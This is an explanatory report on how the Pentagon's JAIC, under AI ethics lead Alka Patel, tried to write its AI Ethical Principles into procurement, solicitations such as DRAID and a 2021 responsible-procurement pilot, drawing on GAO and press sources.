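# Alka Patel on building AI ethics into defense acquisition and industry contracts

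## Patel's job at the Pentagon and the principles to be put into practice

Alka Patel led AI ethics policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) from early 2020 until the start of October 2021. The JAIC opened in 2018 and coordinated military AI for the US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025. In February 2020, DoD adopted five AI Ethical Principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Patel's job was to put them into daily practice through training, processes, governance and tools, the combination DoD calls Responsible AI. Part of that work concerned purchasing. DoD acquires much of its AI from companies, and principles that bind only DoD staff don't cover how those companies choose data and build models.

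In September 2019, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, said the center would hire an ethicist. At the briefing that unveiled the principles, he announced that he had filled the post but did not say who had been hired. Nextgov's *Pentagon Confirms Alka Patel to Lead the Implementation* named her that week and noted that her LinkedIn profile put her on the JAIC's policy team from January 2020. Procurement was among the tasks from the start. The trade outlet MeriTalk quoted the JAIC's spokesperson, Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, as saying that the center's teams would develop procurement guidance along with technical safeguards, organizational controls and training. When Patel left, Nextgov's *DOD Searches for a Responsible AI Lead as the Conflict Landscape Evolves* described the vacant job as steering policies, practices, guidance and metrics for "buying and deploying" AI responsibly.

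It was unclear how much power the job carried. In Nextgov's report, Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the hire but called it only the first step. The second was to give the team real influence over development and deployment, and Sheppard was waiting to see whether the bureaucracy would sideline the team. The JAIC's formal role was to coordinate, and the military services did most of their own buying.

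### The five principles, and who holds the evidence for them

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, after 15 months of consultation. DoD announced them on 24 February 2020 (a later memorandum dates their adoption to 21 February) and applied them to combat and non-combat uses alike. In plainer words than those of the official release, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, they run as follows:

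- Responsible: DoD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, of how its makers developed it and of how it operates. Its methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation are transparent, and an auditor can check them.
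- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses. Its safety, security and effectiveness undergo testing and assurance within those uses, across the whole life cycle.
- Governable: DoD designs systems to fulfill their intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

None of the five principles mentions contractors. The duties fall on "DoD personnel", "the Department" or "the Department's AI capabilities", so they apply to a company only if a contract includes them. Patel made a related point at a conference in January 2021. According to a DOD News reporter's paraphrase, preserved in MilitarySpot's *DoD Incorporating AI Ethics Into Systems Engineering* (2021), Patel said that companies and their employees need assurance that DoD will use what they build ethically, and that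 they in turn need to build it to ethical standards.

Traceability depends most heavily on the supplier. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains why in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Programmers write traditional software as fixed instructions, whereas an AI model learns its task from examples. GAO gives the example of a model that learns to spot submarines in video from images that people have labeled as submarines, perhaps from several viewing angles. If a company trains that model and delivers it to DoD, DoD can run it on new footage and count the errors. But for a full account of where the images came from, who labeled them, which ones the company threw out and why it chose one design over another, DoD depends on the company having kept records, because it can't reconstruct that history from the model.

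Even when records exist, DoD may not be able to see them. A company can treat its training data and methods as its own property, and DoD's right to see them then depends on what it negotiated. GAO interviewed 13 private companies about how they buy AI, and they named intellectual property and data rights among the key factors.

Responsibility for reliability is split more evenly between DoD and the supplier. DoD knows the mission, so it can define the system's uses. It can also carry out its own test and evaluation, which measures whether a system performs as required before and after fielding. But only the supplier can document the tests it ran during development and the changes it makes to the model later. The life-cycle wording matters because a test report from the day of delivery becomes outdated. GAO notes that a deployed system needs continuous monitoring in case new data degrade its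 performance.

In defining "traceable", DoD did not specify who the "relevant" personnel are or how much understanding is "appropriate". A maintenance officer, a test engineer and a commander would each need something different, and a company can't price "appropriate understanding" until a contract specifies which documents it requires. Patel's own explanation was also general. MeriTalk's *JAIC's Ethical AI Lead Marks Progress on Operationalizing Principles* reports that at a 2021 industry event she connected traceability, reliability and governability with a workforce that understands the technology, the data and the development process. She connected the other two principles with representative data sets and awareness of bias.

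### How a defense purchase runs

A purchase starts when the office that needs a system writes a requirement describing what the system must do. Contracting staff may then publish a request for information (RFI), which asks companies what they could offer without committing DoD to buy. Next comes a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the work, the contract terms and the factors officials will use to compare bids. Companies submit proposals, evaluators score them against those factors, and a contracting officer awards a contract to one or more bidders. Sometimes the award creates only an ordering vehicle, a standing agreement that lets offices place individual orders with approved companies later. Each order has its own description of the work. When the company delivers the product, DoD inspects it and accepts or rejects it.

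An ethics requirement can enter at any of these steps, but its force varies greatly from one to another. In the original requirement, it becomes part of what the system has to do, such as letting an operator shut it off. In an RFI, it is a question, useful mainly for learning what records companies keep. The RFP offers the most leverage, since officials can use it to ask bidders to explain their approach, count the answer in the scoring, and oblige the winner to deliver specified documents. If they only ask for an explanation, the answers will have little effect, because officials must judge bids on the factors they announced, and a company owes only what the contract says. Individual orders can add detail that a broad ordering vehicle lacks, such as the exact use for which a model must prove reliable. Acceptance is the last chance to refuse a model that arrives without its records, and by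 then it may be too late to create them.

AI complicates the last step. A DoD acquisition official told GAO that the preferred route for AI was the Software Acquisition Pathway, one of DoD's six routes for different kinds of purchase. This pathway delivers software in rapid, repeated releases. Each release can change how the system performs, so a one-time check at acceptance would cover only the first version.

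### Understanding before policy

The fullest statement of Patel's general approach is the JAIC's January 2021 article *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. In it, Patel said that many of the principles are rooted in sound engineering practice, but that DoD also had to look at its operating structures and culture, including who decides when somebody raises a problem. The JAIC divided the work into four pillars: people, processes, partnerships and policy.

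For the people pillar, the JAIC ran a Responsible AI Champions pilot, in which 15 staff members from different functions studied the principles and looked for ways to apply them. It also taught AI ethics in an October 2020 training pilot for acquisition and product managers, who shape requirements and purchases. For the process pillar, it produced a model card, a short standard record of a trained model, and worked on tools for analyzing harms and assessing risks. The policy pillar consisted mainly of a DoD-wide Responsible AI Subcommittee, launched in March 2020. Its roughly 50 members represented all major components of the department and met monthly.

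The JAIC listed its work on solicitations under the partnerships pillar. It reported that it was modifying its RFIs and RFPs to incorporate Responsible AI and developing strategies jointly with acquisition partners. This placement suggests that, at least at that stage, the JAIC saw contract language more as something to work out with other parties than as a rule to impose.

For policy to be meaningful, Patel said, "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy." The plan was for a strategy and implementation guide, with the JAIC giving central direction and the services free to carry it out in their own way. In Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's AI Center Aims to Advance 'Responsible AI Literacy'* (2021), Patel said DoD had to educate the people who procure AI as well as those who design, develop and use it. "We are trying to create muscle memory," she added. The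 previous year, FedScoop's *How the DOD is developing its AI ethics guidance* described the JAIC's goal as a "shared vocabulary" for everyone from contracting officers to software developers.

This order is reasonable because a contracting officer who doesn't know what a training-data record should contain can't write a useful demand for one, or tell a substantive answer from one that is merely polished. Megan Lamberth, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Nextgov that some of the resistance the JAIC would meet might come from unfamiliarity with AI. But training doesn't bind suppliers, so putting it first delays binding requirements, and a contract that DoD signs while its workforce is still learning will keep its original terms unless both sides agree to change them. The JAIC reduced this problem for itself by working on its own solicitations, but other buying offices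 still had no common rule to follow.

### What Congress and the deputy secretary ordered

Congress addressed AI acquisition in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. Section 235, in U.S. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), gave the secretary of defense 180 days to assess whether DoD had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that any AI it acquires "is ethically and responsibly developed", and how it could best apply ethical AI standards in acquisition processes and supply chains.

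Most of the detail in section 235 concerns the people who advise on AI purchases. The assessment had to cover whether staff in relevant roles had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to give that advice, whether DoD should retain outside consultants to fill gaps, and how far existing processes encouraged or required buyers to consult such experts. It also had to address standards for measuring that consultation. Within 30 days of finishing the assessment, the secretary had to brief the congressional defense committees, including on any deficiencies and the resources needed to fix them. Section 235 did not impose duties on companies or prescribe a contract clause.

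Section 233 of the same act created a board of advisors for the JAIC, with members from universities and the private sector. The board was to advise on ethics, among other subjects, and help develop guidance on hardware procurement and supply chains.

Patel singled out both sections in her comments to Nextgov, saying the act contained new requirements that "can inform and support our efforts in operationalizing" the principles. She welcomed the requirements but did not analyze them or predict what the section 235 assessment would find. When asked whether the ethics team would grow in 2021, she declined to discuss hiring, although staffing was one of the main things Congress wanted to know about. Staffing remained a problem. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that took over responsibility for Responsible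 AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

The second mandate came from inside DoD, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the Department of Defense (2021) memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* on 26 May 2021. Hicks reaffirmed the five principles, applied them to AI "of any scale", and said that DoD would implement them as it "develops, procures, and deploys" AI. Two of the memorandum's six tenets bear directly on buying. The tenet on the acquisition lifecycle called for tools, policies and guidance to apply Responsible AI from a product's planning through its use. The tenet on requirements validation put Responsible AI into all applicable AI requirements, which are set before anyone drafts the RFP. These include the requirements that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of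 senior officers, approved for use across the services.

Hicks gave the coordinating role to the JAIC and set up a Responsible AI Working Council, a senior group with members from across DoD. The JAIC was to train the members using its Champions pilot, which had begun with 15 people, as the model. The council had 120 days to recommend how to integrate Responsible AI into acquisition requirements and supply chain risk management, and 150 days to finish an overall strategy.

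In *DoD Policy Calls for "Responsible AI" in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the law firm Perkins Coie told defense contractors to expect the principles in contract requirements and bid evaluations, and noted that certain JAIC procurements already included them. For DoD as a whole this was a forecast, since the memorandum ordered recommendations on acquisition but did not include a clause that contracting officers could copy.

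The firm calculated that the acquisition report was due on 23 September 2021 and the final strategy on 23 October, about three weeks after Patel left. DoD issued the strategy in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 64 lines of effort in it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the JAIC in 2022, took over the work. In June 2023 GAO found that DoD still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timeline for producing any.

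DoD's leadership has since changed what it wants from contracts. Its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days and to favor models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also made "model objectivity" a primary procurement criterion. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the document omitted the ethical principles. The principles remain in DoD policy, however, and in October 2026 GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements them.

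## What three JAIC solicitations asked companies to show

The JAIC began putting ethics language into its own contracts years before DoD had department-wide guidance on buying AI. It did so in a 2020 task order for warfighting AI and in two 2021 ordering vehicles, one for testing AI and one for preparing data. Patel's connection to these purchases is weak and rests on the January 2021 article, in which the JAIC mentioned both the changes to its RFIs and RFPs and a recent workshop with the World Economic Forum on ethics in procurement. The article didn't identify particular solicitations or who drafted them, so the wording below can safely be attributed only to the JAIC as an organization.

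### The Booz Allen task order

The warfighting purchase was by far the largest. On 18 May 2020 the General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies can use, and the JAIC awarded Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $800 million task order. According to GSA (2020), the company would label, manage and condition data, develop AI products, and move them into new and existing military programs. The trade outlet C4ISRNET reported that the initiative behind the order covered autonomous ground reconnaissance, targeting, and shortening the time between detecting a target and firing on it. The ethics terms mattered a great deal because mistakes in this work could kill people.

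The JAIC released the RFP in March 2020, at most about five weeks after DoD adopted the AI Ethical Principles. The wording of its ethics terms is not public. FedScoop's *JAIC launches pilot for implementing new DOD AI ethics principles* reported that the JAIC had not published the RFP and declined to share the guidance it was giving contractors. A JAIC blog post did disclose that the principles appeared in the statement of work, the part of an RFP that describes what the winner must do, so a term there normally carries over into the contract.

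Abrahamson, the JAIC's spokesperson, told FedScoop that the policy team would give guidance throughout acquisition and development on areas where "we expect vendors to comply". This sounds like a compliance requirement, but the winning company would learn some of what it required only after the award, when it had already set its price.

Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, described the RFP as an experiment. At an event on 27 May 2020, reported by MeriTalk, he said it "would have been one of the first times ever" that DoD had started to embed such policies in practice. He also mentioned a "huge internal debate", which MeriTalk said was about how to incorporate the principles practically in code, so it may have concerned engineering more than contract drafting. Mulchandani did not describe the positions or how the JAIC settled it.

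HigherGov, a procurement database, records six bids for the order, but how much the ethics terms affected the choice among them is unknown. Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) described its role as prime systems integrator, coordinating with other companies in the industry. If one of those companies trained a model, that company would initially hold the training data records that serve as evidence. An ethics term in the task order binds Booz Allen, but it binds a subcontractor only if Booz Allen repeats it in the subcontract. Whether the JAIC required this depends on the same unpublished wording.

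### The test and evaluation vehicle

By early 2021 the JAIC was shifting from building AI products to helping other offices buy and use them. On 11 February it issued an RFP, through an Army contracting office, for blanket purchase agreements for ordering test and evaluation services. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* put the ceiling at more than $249 million. GovConWire's list of the services included developing data sets, building test harnesses (software that runs a model through its tests), analyzing model output, planning tests and writing up the results.

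DEFTECH's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021) reproduces the solicitation's summary, which covers the purpose and scope of the work without mentioning ethics. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021) lists the attachments, which include the AI Ethical Principles as Appendix B, a work statement, and a separate document of instructions and evaluation criteria. Bidders therefore received the principles, but an appendix creates a duty only where another part of the contract refers to it. Neither the summary nor the attachment list shows what the work statement required bidders to do with the principles.

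When the JAIC announced the awards, it justified the whole agreement on ethical grounds. It wrote that responsible and ethical AI lay at the foundation of its mission and that rigorous testing was critical to achieving it. At least one winner, Noblis, described the job in similar terms. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Noblis Secures Prime Position on JAIC's Test and Evaluation BPA*, Noblis would send a team to ensure that JAIC customers' software adhered to the principles.

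A testing contractor produces evidence about someone else's system rather than vouching for its own product, so a report that a model fails in fog may be excellent work. The contractor mainly produces test plans, measurements and reports, which bear directly on whether a system is reliable. They contribute much less to traceability, which depends on the developer's own records.

A place on the contract vehicle is weak evidence of a company's ethics practices. The JAIC expected to award 15 to 25 agreements but awarded them to 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses. An office makes the real choice later, when it asks these vendors to compete for an individual order. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) caps each order at $15 million.

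### DRAID, the data readiness vehicle

The JAIC was most explicit about ethics in its 31 March 2021 RFP for Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID). GovConWire reported that DRAID could be worth $241.6 million over five years. It covers preparing data for AI, from bringing raw data into a system through labeling, and stops just before model training.

JAIC's *Enabling AI Data Readiness in the Department of Defense*, published with the RFP, argued that ethics cannot be "bolted on" to a finished system and that the underlying data matter for responsible development. JAIC committed to including in every order a task requiring contractors to demonstrate how their products "address or instantiate" the AI Ethical Principles, "and/or aid in mitigating ethical risks" across the product's life cycle.

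*CDAO DRAID BOA*, from the contractor MetroStar, lists 13 tasks for DRAID orders. The AI Ethical Principles are Task 4, between cloud integration and data ingestion, and data labeling is Task 11. Unlike a statement of values in a preamble, a separate ethics task can have its own deliverables and deadline. But a contractor might assign Task 4 to a policy writer who never speaks to the people labeling the data.

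Several other parts of the work bear on ethics, too:

- Bias. The JAIC asked for technologies that identify bias in data.
- Representativeness. Contractors would check for data bias and "excluded entities", meaning things the system will encounter that are missing from the data. The JAIC said that this served the principles and also made for the best performance in the field.
- Governance. The tasks included mechanisms for managing and governing data. MetroStar's list also has a task for metadata, the descriptive information attached to a data set.
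- Security. The JAIC wanted contractors to guard against poisoning, in which somebody manipulates training data to damage the resulting system.

Records matter even more because DoD planned to reuse the data. The work statement, as quoted by C4ISRNET, required that data produced under DRAID be available in most cases on cloud platforms for other AI projects. A team that uses a data set years later, for a purpose the original labelers never considered, must rely mostly on the documentation to understand it.

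The JAIC had circulated a draft RFP and received almost 400 questions from industry. In response, it changed its experience requirements so that newer companies could compete, accepted experience from outside government, and allowed teaming in areas where small vendors might need help. It also released a guide to the basic steps of bidding. All the changes the JAIC described were about who could take part. It did not report any change to the ethics task or say whether any of the questions were about that task.

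### Naming the principles, requiring compliance and requiring a demonstration

DRAID used all three kinds of wording, so it shows how they differ. The DRAID work statement includes the AI Ethical Principles as an appendix, according to HigherGov's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID) Services* (2021). The appendix names the principles, so bidders can't later claim they didn't know about them, but on its own it gives DoD nothing to inspect.

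The scope section goes further. As quoted in CDAO's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID) BOA*, it states that contractors' activities on DoD orders "shall be performed while maintaining appropriate security and ethical considerations". These include cybersecurity rules, conflicts of interest and the AI Ethical Principles. MeriTalk summarized this as a duty to adhere to the principles. A company could in theory breach that duty, but DoD would have to discover the problem and then argue about what "appropriate" means. The principles are also much harder to apply than the other items on the list, because they are only a few sentences long and DoD wrote them about its own conduct, whereas a cybersecurity regulation can specify controls for an auditor to check. The scope sentence also covers only DoD orders, although other federal agencies can use DRAID.

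Requiring a demonstration makes the contractor produce the evidence. DoD can object without first finding a violation, since a contractor that submits nothing has failed the task. This makes the requirement the strongest of the three for traceability. But the "and/or" leaves a large gap, because a contractor could describe how its product reduces one ethical risk and never discuss most of the principles. A demonstration also doesn't replace compliance, since a company can explain its bias checks well and still deliver a biased data set.

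The Booz Allen order named the principles, and Abrahamson's remark suggests that it also required some form of compliance. The attachment list for the test and evaluation vehicle shows only that the JAIC named the principles.

### An invented data-labeling order

This example is fictional. Suppose that an Army office uses DRAID to buy labels for drone video, which a different company will use to train a model that finds vehicles. The office supplies 42,600 frames. For the ethics task, the labeling contractor might submit:

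- A source log with the date, location and sensor for every frame. It also gives a reason for each of the 2,600 frames that the contractor discarded, mostly blur or duplication.
- The labeling instructions, with every revision. If the contractor stopped counting tractors as vehicles halfway through, the log shows which frames followed the old rule.
- A quality record. Two people labeled each of the remaining 40,000 frames independently. They disagreed on 2,800 of them (7%), and a senior labeler settled those.
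- A coverage table. Only 4,800 frames (12%) come from night flights and 1,600 (4%) show snow, so the contractor warns against relying on the data for winter operations.
- The name of the manager responsible for the data set, and a procedure for withdrawing a faulty batch and alerting everyone who has trained a model on it.

The log and instructions support traceability. The coverage table addresses unintended bias and helps define the uses for which the eventual model could be reliable. Naming a manager partly addresses responsibility. The contractor can do little about governability, because whoever builds the system determines whether an operator can switch it off.

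This package is useful because the Army can check it. Its analysts could relabel 400 randomly chosen frames and compare their labels with the contractor's. If they disagreed on 40 frames (10%), the contractor would need to explain the discrepancies.

A different contractor might submit two pages describing an annual ethics course for its labelers, managers who care about diverse data, and a committee that reviews sensitive projects. All of this could be true, and it arguably demonstrates "how" the company addresses the principles, but the Army could check almost none of it against the frames.

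### Whether a written narrative is enough

The JAIC's published wording doesn't rule out the two-page version, because it doesn't require a demonstration to be a test, a data record or a live trial. Each order would have to specify the form.

The instructions for placing orders don't encourage offices to do that. In its ordering guide for DRAID, CDAO (2025) provides a model letter for requesting "written technical and price proposals" from vendors and recommends giving them ten calendar days to respond. Few companies could assemble new evidence in that time. CDAO also suggests criteria for judging proposals, including staffing, areas of expertise and knowledge of the customer's organization. Neither this list nor the equivalent one for test and evaluation includes ethics, although offices can add their own criteria to both. The checklist for requesting a DRAID order doesn't have an ethics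 item either, even though the JAIC committed to including the task in every order.

Oversight after the award is similarly loose. Ordering is decentralized, and the contracting officer in charge of DRAID imposes "no approvals, coordination, or oversight" on the officers who place orders. The CDAO does review outside agencies' draft work statements to confirm that the work falls within DRAID's scope, and it could notice a missing ethics task then. But the form that offices file after an award has 11 items, such as the price and the number of bidders, and none concerns ethics. The CDAO couldn't tell from those forms how many contractors had completed the ethics task or what they submitted.

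The guide's advice on monitoring, "Don't inspect the process, just the outputs," also creates a problem for traceability, which is largely about how someone made the data. The advice is normal for buying services by results, where the government doesn't want to manage a contractor's methods. An office can get around the problem by listing the source log and labeling instructions as deliverables, which makes the record of the process an output. Otherwise, an inspector who follows the guide may look only at the finished labels.

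Evidence of enforcement is also missing. The public notices and ordering guides for the two vehicles don't give a scoring weight or a pass mark for ethics, or record any bid that failed on ethics grounds. Offices set the weights for each order themselves. In May 2021, the contracting office for DRAID announced in *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development (DRAID) Services* (2021) that it had received many proposals and would not release the status of individual ones until it had finished choosing. Bids could therefore have been rejected on ethics grounds without the public knowing. The criteria for the Booz Allen order are unpublished.

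Potomac Officers Club reported that Paravision, a facial recognition company that won a place on DRAID, would use its ethics committee to ensure that use of its software complied with the JAIC's AI ethics. Paravision's president, Benji Hutchinson, praised the Pentagon for vetting vendors on ethics. An ethics committee is closer to the two-page narrative than to the source log, but this was publicity about the award, and Paravision may have given DoD much more.

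The ordering guides don't set a penalty specific to ethics, but general penalties apply. DoD must rate contractors' performance on service orders of $1 million or more, including how well they met the order's requirements, and other offices can consult those ratings when choosing among later bids. False statements are riskier. The National Law Review warns defense contractors that misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data can lead to allegations under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. A company that invents a labeling procedure is therefore taking a legal risk, which gives a written narrative some weight. The same risk may also discourage precise claims. A claim of a 7% disagreement rate is easier to prove false than a general claim about commitment to quality, so a cautious lawyer might prefer the vaguer text unless the order requires numbers.

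The DRAID wording has outlasted the JAIC. CDAO's *Data Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Development*, updated since the department changed its name, still includes the AI Ethical Principles in its scope of work. The ordering period ends in March 2027.

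## The 2021 procurement pilot and the fit between company and Pentagon practices

The ethics terms in DRAID and the JAIC's other solicitations each covered a single purchase or contract vehicle. On 27 July 2021 the JAIC announced a pilot of a general review process to ensure that the AI it acquired was consistent with the AI Ethical Principles. Patel, by then chief of Responsible AI, spoke publicly for the project, making it the clearest link between her and a specific piece of procurement work.

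### A review process inside Tradewind

According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Pilot a Responsible AI Procurement Process* (2021), the JAIC would use the pilot to review what it bought and to give companies that wanted to work with DoD clear guidance on what it expected of them. The Institute, a nonprofit that builds governance tools and provides certification, would support the work.

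Patel's stated reason was that a "tactical" procurement process was "essential for creating the necessary safeguards aligned with our AI Ethics Principles" (Edwards, 2021, *JAIC Announces Responsible AI Procurement Pilot; Alka Patel Quoted*). She added that it would help carry out the tenets in the then two-month-old Hicks memorandum. Will Roberts, the JAIC's chief of acquisition, emphasized speed more, saying that the center had to work with partners to allow "the accelerated adopting and scaling of AI" in a responsible manner. Neither described the checks, who would carry them out, or what would happen to a purchase that failed.

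The JAIC planned to develop and test the protocols through Tradewind, a program for buying AI faster that it ran with the Indiana Innovation Institute (IN3). Tradewind was meant to produce new processes, guidelines and assessments for evaluating and buying AI. It suited the pilot because other offices could in principle adopt whatever worked.

Tradewind had already gathered some advice on Responsible AI. The JAIC's *Request for Information (RFI) Release* (2021) invited organizations and individuals to describe tools, services and expertise that could help DoD adopt the memorandum's tenets. The RFI had nine categories, including governance assessment, training, and research and development. The JAIC said the answers would help inform future acquisition and advisory services. But the RFI closed on 14 July, 13 days before the JAIC announced the pilot, so most of the pilot's design probably came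 from earlier work.

That earlier work included a workshop on responsible procurement that the JAIC held with the World Economic Forum in late 2020. The Forum had released a guidebook for government buyers, *AI Procurement in a Box*, that June. It created the guidebook with the British government, Deloitte and Splunk, according to its *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022). The Responsible AI Institute had worked with the Forum on the guidelines in 2019, so both of the JAIC's outside partners had started with civilian purchasing. The Forum's examples of government AI were tax services, law enforcement, health and education. A military buyer would have had to adapt the material for systems whose uses, data and failures may be secret.

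### The Institute's larger aim

The Responsible AI Institute wanted more than the JAIC had announced. Its *Importance and Impact of Responsible Procurement of AI* proposed using public spending to spread responsible AI. Companies would have to follow responsible AI principles before they could bid on government AI contracts, and the Institute wanted the same condition for private contracts.

Under a review process, any company can bid and officials examine the particular system it offers, whereas under a prerequisite, they read a proposal only if the company has proved its adherence. The Institute argued that a prerequisite would create a level playing field, and it would at least keep careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But someone would have to define and certify adherence, and small companies may struggle with the cost. The Institute also had an interest in the outcome,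 since it was developing a certification for responsible AI with the World Economic Forum.

The announcement does not show that the JAIC accepted this larger aim, which would have been hard to carry out because there was no agreed standard to certify against. Ashley Casovan, the Institute's executive director, acknowledged a related gap two years later, saying in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* that industry did not yet have a best practice or standard for integrating third-party AI tools. In the same article, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, said that certifying such tools as responsible would require minimum standards that did not exist.

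Neither the JAIC nor the Institute appears to have published any results from the pilot, including protocols, a count of the purchases reviewed, or an example of a system that the JAIC turned down or sent back. Patel left about two months after the announcement, and the CDAO replaced the JAIC the following year. It is unclear whether the pilot contributed to later guidance or even reviewed a purchase. The Forum, by contrast, published a report on its experience with the guidebook, including two pilots in Brazil with the São Paulo metro and the Hospital das Clínicas.

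### Patel on what companies bring with them

Patel had talked about suppliers at two events earlier in 2021. No source connects her remarks to the design of the pilot, but they concern the same problem of getting companies and DoD to work to compatible standards.

The first event was the Defense One summit in January, where Patel said that companies need assurance their technology will be used ethically and have a duty to build it ethically. According to the report MilitarySpot republished, she also said DoD should discuss ethics with allies so that everyone understood how it affected interoperability.

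DoD can write the company's side of this bargain into a contract, as the JAIC's solicitations show. DoD's own side is weaker because it rests on the AI Ethical Principles, which give a supplier some assurance about use but are department policy that DoD can change without asking its suppliers. A company that wants a firmer assurance has to negotiate one or set its own usage limits, which became a matter of open dispute in 2026.

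At an event held by ACT-IAC, a group that brings together government and industry technology staff, Patel said that companies selling AI to DoD might have "their own principles or perhaps their own processes". Engineers normally use "interoperability" to mean that systems can exchange data and work together. According to MeriTalk, Patel wanted the discussion to also cover interoperability of culture, process and principles, so that DoD and the companies could build trust.

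A company's ethics review and the Army's requirements can both be reasonable and still not match, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company reviews each new version of its object-detection model for bias. Its review form lists the model's accuracy across customer photographs from 14 countries, and its ethics board approves the model for "general commercial use". An Army office wants to use the model to find vehicles in drone video. To meet the reliable principle, it needs accuracy figures by altitude, weather and terrain for that one explicit use. The company's form doesn't include them, so somebody has to run new tests, and the contract should specify who pays.

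Patel did not settle whether DoD or the company should change its process. If DoD imposes its own forms, it can compare records across suppliers, but a commercial company may have to duplicate its paperwork for one customer. Accepting each company's forms makes bidding cheaper but comparison harder. DRAID's demonstration task did not specify the form of the evidence, which is closer to the second option. The pilot promised "clear guidance and expectations," which is closer to the first, but without published protocols it is hard to know how much the JAIC meant to prescribe.

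### Patel's later answer on third-party tools

Patel returned to the subject after leaving government, when MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of 18 experts whether responsible AI programs effectively address the risks of third-party AI tools. Patel strongly disagreed that they do. Patel answered in the first half of 2023, since the question was the first put to that year's panel, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are Responsible AI Programs Ready for Generative AI?*, and BCG (2023) announced the resulting report on 20 June.

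Patel gave three reasons, all printed in full by MIT Sloan Management Review:

- Immaturity. Responsible AI programs were "still nascent". They depended on organizational structure, internal policies, expertise, staffing and resources, which were at different stages of development.
- Interoperability. A supplier and a customer can have tools, documents and governance that address similar issues but work differently in practice. The customer has to reconcile them.
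- Sustainability. Technology and regulation keep changing, so the customer needs ways to go on evaluating, updating and integrating the tool "post-procurement".

The second reason is nearly the same as her point at the ACT-IAC event. The third implies that even a thorough review before purchase, such as the one the JAIC planned, would cover only part of the risk. However, Patel was answering a question about organizations in general and did not mention DoD's program, so her answer is not evidence of how well the JAIC's program worked.

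Half of the panel agreed or strongly agreed with the statement that Patel rejected. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, as MIT Sloan Management Review noted, some panelists described what programs do and others what they ought to do. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI, an AI assurance company, was closer to Patel, saying that many companies do not carry out tailored assessments of the AI they buy because they lack the money, expertise or policies.

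The survey behind the project is weaker support than it first appears. BCG reported that third-party tools caused 55% of AI-related failures, but also that 53% of organizations used only third-party tools. With that many organizations relying on them entirely, third-party tools would account for a large share of failures even if they were no riskier than tools built in-house.

### AI that arrives without a solicitation

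The JAIC's approach depends on officials being able to write down what they want and ask companies to respond. The main objection is that governments acquire a lot of AI in other ways. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), a study of US cities, notes that several scholars see competitive solicitations, vendor selection and contract negotiations as chances to encourage responsible practice. But cities acquire much of their AI outside competitive solicitations, and an ethics section in an RFP would not apply to those purchases.

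Federal agencies have a similar problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at DoD and three civilian agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. It found several routes that bypass or weaken the step at which an agency sets AI requirements.

Agencies sometimes acquire AI as a feature inside another product. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. An agency can get new capabilities quickly this way, but if the contract has no AI terms, it has less protection against surprises, including "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time.

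Existing contracts cause a different difficulty. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted an AI tool for natural disaster planning but could not award a new contract in time to meet its deadlines, so it used an existing one. Officials then found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. This obstacle applies to Patel's answer about evaluating tools after procurement, since an agency may want to keep testing but have no contractual means to make the supplier help.

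DoD also uses other transaction agreements, which are generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. In July 2025 it awarded four leading AI companies such agreements, worth up to $200 million each. Other transaction agreements can attract companies that don't normally work with the government, and officials can still negotiate ethics terms into them. But GAO has warned that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

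This evidence shows that the gap exists, but not how large it is at DoD. Cities buy different things under different rules, and GAO's 13 cases were not a representative sample. The objection also applies less to agencies that buy from the same supplier repeatedly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that early contracts for Maven, which analyzes imagery to identify potential targets, lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They wrote increasingly specific requirements into the follow-on contracts. A buyer can therefore recover from a poor first contract if it has enough leverage to change the terms of the next one.

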